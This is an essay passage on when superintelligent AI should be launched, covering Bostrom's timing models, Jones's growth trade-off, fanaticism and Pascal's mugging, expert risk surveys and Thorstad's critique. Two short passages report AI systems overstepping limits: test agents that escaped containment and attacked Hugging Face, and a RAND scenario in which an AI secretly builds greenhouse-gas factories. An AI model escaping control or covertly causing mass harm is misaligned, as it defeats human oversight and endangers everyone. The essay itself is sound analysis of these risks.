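Within the average, people of different ages and health have sharply conflicting interests in when AI is launched. Suppose the woman of seventy with cancer has an even chance of dying within two years, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. The formula implies that she should prefer an immediate launch at any risk up to 77 per cent. The healthy boy of ten loses practically nothing by waiting, because his chance of dying this year is already lower than the model assumes anyone's will be after a successful launch. Thirty years of such research would bring a 50 per cent risk down to 2 per cent, and he could expect to be alive at the end of it.

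Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

One could object that the woman has already had her seventy years, and that the boy is worse off because he might never get his. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which years beyond about seventy add little to a life and the best launch date would be much later. He replies that old age seems to add little because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange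 for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't settle whether they may ask a child to accept a greater risk of death so that they can.

The argument about the poor also assumes that they would get the treatment. If only half the world got it, average life expectancy after a launch would be 720 years, and a 94 per cent risk would still be acceptable under the simplest model. But the people left out would gain no years, so any risk would only lower their life expectancy.

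### Fast to the capability, slow to release

Safety has improved at a steady rate so far, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers build a system capable of becoming superintelligent. They could then test that system directly instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with safety research. This burst of progress would not last, because the easy discoveries would come first.

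In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then research reduces the danger by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, then falls back to 5 per cent. Research removes nearly half of the remaining danger in the first sixteen months with the finished system, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best policy is to pause for those sixteen months and then launch.

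If developers could also reach the system sooner, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years and still pause for sixteen months. The paper's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these figures, the chance of extinction at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20 per cent, but everyone would get the benefits five years earlier.

Another version adds safety tests that dangerous systems tend to fail and safe ones to pass. The best plan is then to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, rather than fix a date in advance. The imagined tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

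The plan assumes that developers can safely contain a very capable system while they study it. The agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that. The plan also assumes that companies that have raced to build such a system will be willing to pause once they have it, with rivals months behind and investors waiting. Bostrom's numbers for the burst of progress are assumptions too, and without the burst there would be much less reason to hurry towards the dangerous system.

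### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

Before he proposed spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on AI safety, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for economic growth. In the paper's model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year that it runs. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times what she consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore gives her an expected loss worth 6 per cent of her annual consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10 per cent, so it is worth doing.

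As she gets richer, further consumption matters less to her and staying alive matters relatively more. She should stop when a year of life is worth ten times her annual consumption, because a 1% risk of extinction is then as bad for her as losing 1% × 10 = 10% of that consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing, she reaches that point when she is 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is one in three.

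Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. Jones also tries a formula in which wellbeing is bounded, meaning that no amount of wealth can raise it above a certain level:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is 6 now and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. She should stop running the AI after four and a half years, when the total risk taken will have reached 4 per cent. If the AI carried a 2 per cent risk each year instead of 1 per cent, she shouldn't start it at all.

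This model assumes that incomes would not grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in ‘The AI Dilemma’, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and finds that people should accept less risk, since they would get richer anyway. He also tests a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays the growth from AI. He later found an error in his code for a related calculation of the ideal length of a pause, and in the corrected results pausing is the best choice in some cases.

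Jones finds that people should accept a much higher extinction risk if AI also lengthens their lives. Under the bounded formula, a person whose income would otherwise grow at 2 per cent should accept a one-off extinction risk of 4.9 per cent to get growth of 10 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, she should accept a risk of 29 per cent. He explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but in the model a year in someone's second century is worth as much as a year in her first, apart from ordinary discounting.

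The higher acceptable risk depends mostly on the assumption that extra years of life don't quickly lose their value. If they do, as on the full cup view, living to 200 adds less value, much as a third car does, and the acceptable risk falls back towards 5 per cent. Economists have plenty of evidence about what people will pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying this year, but hardly any about how much they would value a second century of life.

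### If the medicine is less impressive, or arrives anyway

Nobody knows whether ageing can be reversed, so 1,400 years is a guess. Suppose superintelligence adds only a tenth as much to life expectancy, 136 years instead of 1,360, or a hundredth as much, which would still be a great achievement in medicine. The simplest model and the timing model then give:

| Years gained | Life expectancy after launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait from 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk at launch |
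|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 1,400 | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 136 | 176 | 77% | 11.5 years | 15% |
| 13.6 | 53.6 | 25% | 22 years | 5% |

On this way of counting, a gain one-tenth as large would still justify a surprisingly high risk and would lengthen the wait by only two years, so the argument does not depend on anyone living for a thousand years. But if superintelligence were about as useful as the best medicine of the last century, the wait would more than double.

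All these figures assume that without superintelligence people would go on dying at today's rate. Critics complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that scientists, or less capable AI, will extend lives anyway. Bostrom does consider what would happen if they did, and finds that if people could foresee a 90 per cent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten would now. He agreed in reply that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said that progress has been slow.

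If ordinary medicine raised the average person's remaining years from 40 to 100, the 97 per cent figure would fall only to 93. But under the timing model, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to 8 per cent instead of 19 per cent. People who want AI aimed at cancer and people who want a slower race to superintelligence therefore have compatible aims, since each cure found with existing systems means fewer people die during the wait.

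### Benefits that come late, or never

A delay postpones the benefits of AI for everyone who survives it and denies them only to those who die in the meantime. Even if drug testing and distribution take ten years after a launch, a two-year delay still means two more years of deaths before treatments arrive, because the whole schedule moves back by two years.

The timing model greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom gets his yearly death rate by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left. At that rate, 2.5 per cent, 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the actual number. The real rate is about 0.8 per cent, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later. If we put the real rate into his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent, and the wait from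 a starting risk of 50 per cent is nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The true wait would be a little shorter, since today's population would be older and dying faster by the end.

The same correction undermines the advice to hurry. In the scenario that skips five years of development, about 310 million people who would have died in those years might live, but the chance of extinction rises from 20 to 26 per cent, which adds about 470 million expected deaths.

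A pause could also become permanent, and the benefits of AI would then be lost rather than delayed. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might also move to secret or military projects, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive when it ends. He thinks the safest pause is one where the leading company uses up its head start, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, he puts the current lead at only a few months, which may be too short for the safety work.

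Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, the pause has to reduce the danger by a further four or five percentage points to make up for that chance. This serious risk is a good reason to prefer a pause with a fixed end. But a list of things that might go wrong doesn't show how likely they are, and he concedes that campaigning for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

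### Whether anyone would take the bet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks. He writes that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, they wouldn't say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the paper offers no evidence that people would accept such a bet either.

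The version of the model in which extra years have diminishing value uses estimates from health economics, which come from choices about ordinary lifespans. Leaving discounting aside, these estimates imply that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 102 years. I doubt many people would. If I'm right, the model understates how cautious people are, and the error is likely to grow when the prize is 1,400 years.

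A defender could say that people haven't grasped how good a longer life would be. Häggström calls this paternalism, and says he does not favour the kind that gives people longer lives but carries a 95 per cent chance of killing them all. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and Häggström thinks a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds the paper's omission of consent shockingly elitist.

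He also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that can encourage people to rush, while leaving himself able to answer any critic by saying that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom told other critics much the same thing, that a person-affecting view might be one part of a sensible morality and is worth studying separately. Studying one view separately is normal in philosophy, and the paper states its limits clearly. But "swift to harbor" is practical advice, which one part of morality can't support alone.

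The comparison with surgery also assumes that death is the worst possible result, and the models include no worse outcome. Some critics fear that a badly controlled superintelligence, or one that obeyed only a few powerful people, could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. A 10 per cent chance of a future as bad as the good one is good would cancel out 10 percentage points of the chance of success.

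### What counting only the living leaves out

Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also be read as the share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that the simplest model would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Nearly everyone would call that an atrocity. Yet it seems better than a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because 240 million people would survive and could have children.

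Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. He added that everyone would have equal prospects beforehand but extremely unequal fates afterward. Both points are good objections to the massacre, but they don't make the gamble on extinction any better. Jones admits that his own model also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance of extinction, and he notes that people who see a difference might accept less risk.

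Many living people care whether humanity continues, apart from any duty to people who don't yet exist. Critics thought it strange to call a policy best for existing people while ignoring that concern. Bostrom discusses love for children and grandchildren, which is a reason to wait, but thinks love for parents and grandparents roughly balances it. He also told the critics that governments do little for distant generations in practice. That may be true, but a government can spend very little on the year 2500 and still care whether anyone is alive then.

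A little concern for later generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait to launch AI. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. In the timing model, the launch comes after 9 years, when the risk is 32 per cent, and people have a life expectancy of 774 years. One critic proposed testing the case where people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. They could then wait nearly 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16 per cent and still leave them a life expectancy of almost 700 years.

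Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would still not wait forever, because other disasters could happen first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The difference shows up in how much safety each further year of delay has to produce. If the current risk from AI is 10 per cent:

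| What the delay puts at risk | Fall in AI risk that justifies another year |
|---|---|
| Existing people, dying at the timing model's rate of 2.5% a year | 2.2 percentage points |
| Existing people, dying at the real rate of about 0.8% a year | 0.6 percentage points |
| Humanity's survival, with a 1 in 30 chance per century of an existential pandemic | 0.03 percentage points |

The last row uses Ord's estimate for pandemics and ignores every other danger, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher. If a year of research cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point, from 10 per cent to 9, that is too little to justify the delay at the death rate in Bostrom's model, but enough at the actual death rate, even if we count only people already born.

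## Does expected-value reasoning fail when the chance is tiny and the stakes are vast?

Counting people who have not been born yet changes the arithmetic far more than any death rate does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom imagined a fairly modest future, with a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each (10¹⁶ is a one followed by 16 zeros). Suppose somebody lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million:

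10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ = 100 million lives

If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves an expected 80 lives. On Bostrom's figure, it is worth more than preventing every malaria death for 160 years, though nobody could ever detect that the risk had changed. The woman of seventy with cancer and the 400 people without work in Malaysia make almost no difference to a total that large. Bostrom meant his figure to be cautious, and philosophers who allow for people settling the galaxy have considered estimates as high as 10³⁶ future lives.

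### The mugger's offer

Fanaticism is the view that any nonzero chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is valuable enough. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept this. If the modest good is worth v and the chance is p, the chance is better whenever the outcome is worth more than v ÷ p. Because v ÷ p is finite, ruling out infinite values doesn't remove the problem.

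Yudkowsky described the best-known example, Pascal's mugging, in 2007. In one version, an unarmed man stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. In return, he promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give you a thousand extra years of happy life. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that he is telling the truth, so you refuse. He then raises his offer to 10³⁰ years, which makes the expected value of handing over your wallet a quadrillion happy years. If you still hesitate, he can raise the offer again.

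Giving bigger promises less credence helps only if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If the person making the promise adds three zeros to it, you would have to think him at least a thousand times less likely to keep it, and it is hard to see what would justify a drop that large.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) shows why it is so hard to reject such offers on principle. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, so she accepts. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the number of years on her ticket has 50,000 zeros, but the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance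 of working, and she dies that night.

If she was right to make every trade, she was right to swap a certain year of life for a minuscule chance of a vast prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, and it amounts to fanaticism. If she should have stopped somewhere, she should have refused at that point to lower her chance by a thousandth, however large the prize, which they call timid. She could also say that each ticket was better than the one before it but that the last was worse than the first. Her preferences would then form a cycle, and the devil could charge her a small fee for every swap until she was back where she started with less money.

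In his 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments resembles the story of the tickets. Another is that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which her choices can't affect, before she can decide between saving one person for certain and taking a very long shot at saving trillions. Needing to know this seems about as absurd as paying the mugger.

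Wilkinson answers the easiest objection to fanaticism, that its conclusions are ridiculous, by pointing out that its rivals have ridiculous conclusions too. But this does less to justify acting on fanaticism. If every theory of tiny probabilities has a serious drawback, an official has little reason to let one of them override considerations she has good evidence for, such as the deaths that delaying a medicine would cause.

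### Ignoring small chances, or capping value

In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it.

The main objection to a cut-off is that we can divide almost any danger into risks small enough to ignore. Suppose a thousand separate safety measures would each lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Under Buffon's rule, a government should reject them all, and so lose a combined reduction of 1 in 1,000, which would save 8 million expected lives among people now alive. If it assessed the measures in groups instead, its decision would depend on how it grouped them. Likewise, a million factories could each impose a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody and treat that risk as zero, although together they would kill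 one person on average.

A different escape is to set an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace. Few of us would swap that for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. One simple formula with a limit is:

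V(n) = C × (1 − e^(−n/C))

Here n is the number of good lives ever lived and C is the cap. Each life adds slightly less value than the one before, and the total never reaches C. If C is 100 billion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any future, however large, is worth at most a tenth of a life, which doesn't justify paying the mugger.

But every life counts toward the cap, so the more people have lived, the less saving one more is worth. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so under the formula, saving someone today is worth less than a third as much as saving one of the first human beings. If a trillion happy aliens have also lived in another galaxy, that fraction falls to about one seventy-thousandth. Raising the cap reduces this problem but makes the gambles attractive again. With a cap of 10¹⁶ lives, past lives hardly affect the value of saving someone today, but a one-in-a-trillion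 chance of a vast payoff can again be worth nearly 10,000 lives.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

These puzzles matter for AI only if the chance of catastrophe, or of preventing it, is tiny. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers about the chance of catastrophe since 2016. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One of the main questions, which 1,321 of them answered, was how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

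AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

Other forecasters have considered narrower outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the superforecasters' low estimates, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions the experts' higher figure. IDM mainly covers a study in which 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 dangers anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The study itself, *Prioritization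 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists only nine participants who worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
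| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Below 5% |
| Specialists in AI risk, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 dangers |

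These figures measure different outcomes, though people often quote them as if they were comparable. In the last row, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The two surveys of AI researchers include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control, so a median of 10 per cent doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

Only a tenth of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The 2024 survey probably also reached too few researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less, and it predates the events of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and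 catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, a preference that depends on their values as well as their expectations.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in a December 2024 survey put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that there is no consensus for outsiders to trust. One of his readers replied that 2 per cent and 17 per cent call for much the same response, which is to try to make the chance far smaller. The reader has a point, because although experts who differ by a factor of 25 don't know much, hardly any of them put the chance near the one in a quadrillion of the mugging.

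### From the whole risk to one policy

Even if the risk of extinction is not tiny, a law might reduce it only by a tiny amount. Suppose a law removes one hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the law saves about 300,000 expected lives among people now alive, and if the risk is 10 per cent, it saves 8 million. If the law removes only one millionth of the risk, it saves between 30 and 800 expected lives.

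So the answer varies 26-fold between the superforecasters' and the pessimists' estimates of the danger, but 10,000-fold across the assumptions about what the law achieves. Most surveys cover only the size of the danger. The 272 specialists also considered what would happen if governments and companies adopted cost-effective safeguards. They expected all 24 risks to fall, but five to stay above 10 per cent.

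A small effect doesn't by itself make a policy like the mugger's offer. A single seat belt will probably never save anyone, but millions of them save thousands of people. Someone who spends her career on AI safety may have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, but if ten thousand such careers would together lower the risk by a percentage point, her career is much like a single seat belt. Her case is more like the mugging if nobody has good reason to think that even the ten thousand careers would help. The one-in-a-million estimate would then be a guess, and it would be just as reasonable to guess that her chance is a thousand times smaller, or that her work would raise the risk.

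### Whether to use the numbers at all

Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, recently called a 10 per cent chance of disaster "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They regard the figures as guesses, and think that stating them as numbers misleads people about how much anyone knows. An insurer can base a probability on thousands of similar cases, and an astronomer can base one on the laws of motion, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory of how one would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people it restricts, many of whom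 would not accept an expert's guess as a reason.

Defenders of such estimates usually describe them as subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another but need not match anything in the world. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance and survival 90 per cent meets this requirement, and so does someone who gives them 0.001 and 99.999 per cent.

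A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal focuses more on how a catastrophe would come about. Its writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of disaster, and they want forecasters to set out each step between a capable AI system and mass deaths. They discuss a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of ways that AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everybody, though enough to kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions. It did not rule out an AI secretly producing enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The essayists find it odd to suppose that an AI could hide factories on that scale but couldn't build more bombs. They conclude that policymakers should worry less about extinction and more about what people might do with AI, such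 as making biological weapons.

This is good advice on where to look. An official who counts only living people should care nearly as much about a war that kills billions as about extinction, and she can do more about a danger when she knows how it would unfold. But the essay is too quick to dismiss the alarming incidents of 2026 on the grounds that they all involved systems being tested. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, a real company that had not agreed to take part.

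Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers a better precedent for taking a remote danger seriously. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. The first bomb test took place three years later. AI researchers have no similar equation to solve, so they rely on one another's opinions.

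A government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide, and its decision will be sensible only if the probability lies within some range. It can therefore start by working out that range. If delaying a new model for a year would cause 10,000 deaths by holding up medicines, the delay still saves lives overall as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800,000. Officials then don't need to know whether the total risk is 2 per cent or 20, but they do have to judge whether a year of testing could plausibly reduce it by that much, and they can ask the testers how they would use the time. Their judgement is still a guess, though one that is easier to examine than an estimate of the total risk.

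Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, such as better protection against cyberattacks. But a policy should arguably also be adequate if the risk is high. Not knowing a probability is no evidence that it is low, and a government that adopts only measures with other benefits is in effect acting as if it is low. Harford mentions that the AI forecasting project also predicts smaller disasters, such as AI killing a thousand people. Checking those predictions is one way to learn more about the risk before it is too late to matter.

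### A dangerous future is a shorter one

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument and counts future people, but still thinks Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives is far too high. He explains that humanity would have to survive a billion years, or ten million centuries, for 10¹⁶ people to live. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be below about two in a million per century, whereas Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at one in six. So if Bostrom's reduction refers to the risk over the whole billion years, it is an enormous change that depends mostly on people who will live long after us.

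Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out what happens if we can change only the risk in our own century. Let v be the value of a century of human life. The future is then worth:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1 per cent it is nearly a thousand. Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of extinction falls by f × r, and surviving this century is worth v ÷ r, which includes everything that comes after it. The gain is:

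f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

In this model, halving the risk of extinction is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. The case for preventing extinction therefore doesn't get stronger as the danger rises, although people usually assume it does.

We can apply the model to Bostrom's own scenario, in which a billion people live in each century. If somebody lowers this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point, the expected number of lives gained depends on how dangerous later centuries are:

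| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| None for a billion years | 100 million |

(The 50 is below the 80 lives saved among people alive today only because the scenario has a billion people and we have 8 billion.)

The correction can change which programmes look worthwhile. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by a hundredth. In one of their models, the programme cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved, less than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need. When Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme affects only this century, the cost rises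 to between $35,000 and $100,000.

Future generations may also be smaller than Bostrom assumed. In most rich countries women have fewer than two children on average, and in one projection that Thorstad cites, no more than about 30 billion people are still to be born, even if no disaster ever happens. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth 300 lives. Nobody can forecast birth rates a thousand years ahead, though, and a small population could grow again.

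The strongest reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. Ord and others believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall very low. Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value of reducing risk, but only if the period is short. If you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend and can then expect a long life, you should do almost anything to survive the weekend. If the same danger will last all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and it would be better to enjoy the time you have. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

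Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon, because new technology is the main reason for thinking the risk is high now, and later technology will be more powerful. He leaves aside the idea that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting one well-run authority in charge of every other risk. That version matters most for AI policy, and it would make the next few decades extremely important. It also assumes that we could trust such an authority.

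Someone who is unsure whether the risk will fall can give each view some weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will soon fall to one in a million per century, and a 99 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. Bostrom's reduction is then worth about 100,000 lives. The calculation is correct, but practically all of that value again comes from a view that she thinks is probably false, because the stakes are so much larger if it is true.

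### Whose future counts

People who care about the far future also disagree about what would make it valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists could soon make weapons capable of killing everyone, and a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. But the government would be authoritarian and would make every later century 5 per cent worse. The future would have 95 per cent of its potential value in expectation with this government, compared with 99 per cent without it. So even someone who counts every future person could reject emergency powers over AI that might become permanent.

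Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, questions whether human extinction would destroy the future's value. If AI killed everybody, the AI systems would remain and might build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everybody would leave no one to build one. Barnett says that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, because 8 billion people would die, but he denies that it would be bad on a cosmic scale. He would therefore accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in some cases to get life-saving medicine sooner. In his opinion, people willing to pause AI even if billions die early are the ones who undervalue human life.

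Barnett's argument requires an AI civilisation to be about as good as ours on average, but the AI systems might feel nothing, or might fill the galaxy with things nobody has any reason to want. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one and a 10 per cent chance that it would be worthless. Human extinction would then destroy a tenth of the future's value on average, and a tenth of 10¹⁶ lives is still 10¹⁵ lives. If an AI civilisation would be better than ours on average, human extinction would have a higher expected value than survival, by the same calculation that made it look like the worst possible outcome.

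Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that some people would follow the calculation that far. His article *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) attacks total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, whoever feels it. The article doesn't name Barnett. If an AI could get more pleasure than a person from the same electricity, the theory implies that the AI should get it. Shulman and Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks argues that the theory is common among influential employees of AI companies, that most of the public rejects it, and that the government should treat it as a threat from inside those companies.

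The essay's evidence about the companies is thin. It relies heavily on friendships, marriages and links to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation), and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. One researcher says that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but that figure is only an estimate. The essay's objection to the theory itself is much stronger. Anyone who defends AI safety by adding up future happiness has to hope that the total favours human beings.

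Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This would rule out replacing humanity with happier machines. But it would also seem to let an engineer in California care less about a farmer in Kenya than about her neighbour when she decides what risks to impose on both, which is incompatible with the belief that every life has equal worth.

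### If future people are left out

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse because of all the people who would never live. If only existing people count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse, because it kills 80 million more people. On that view, the only reason to treat extinction as a special kind of disaster is that many living people want humanity to continue, and the claim that AI safety should come before mosquito nets loses most of its support.

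The danger to people now alive still counts in full, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify paying for small reductions in it. Even Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point would save 3.4 American lives on average. At $10 million per life, that would justify spending $34 million, if someone could show that the money would achieve the reduction.

People can also object that the risk from AI is imposed unfairly, without knowing whether it is 1 per cent or 10 and without mentioning anyone's descendants. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, thinks forecasts of doom are mostly guesswork, but she told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Her objection is a reason for a government to restrain AI companies, but not to impose a delay that would lose living people more years of life than it saved them.

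## Does work on catastrophic risk come at the expense of people harmed by AI now?

Some critics object that the argument about extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. To judge this objection, we need to know how badly off these people are, and whether anyone would do more for them if talk of catastrophe stopped.

### Data workers

AI systems learn from text, pictures and video that people have sorted and labelled, and someone has to view the worst of it to teach a system what to refuse. Outsourcing companies in Kenya and other African countries do much of this work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Mathenge, Okinyi and colleagues, 2025) describes workers who have precarious jobs and are invisible to users. Several of the researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union.

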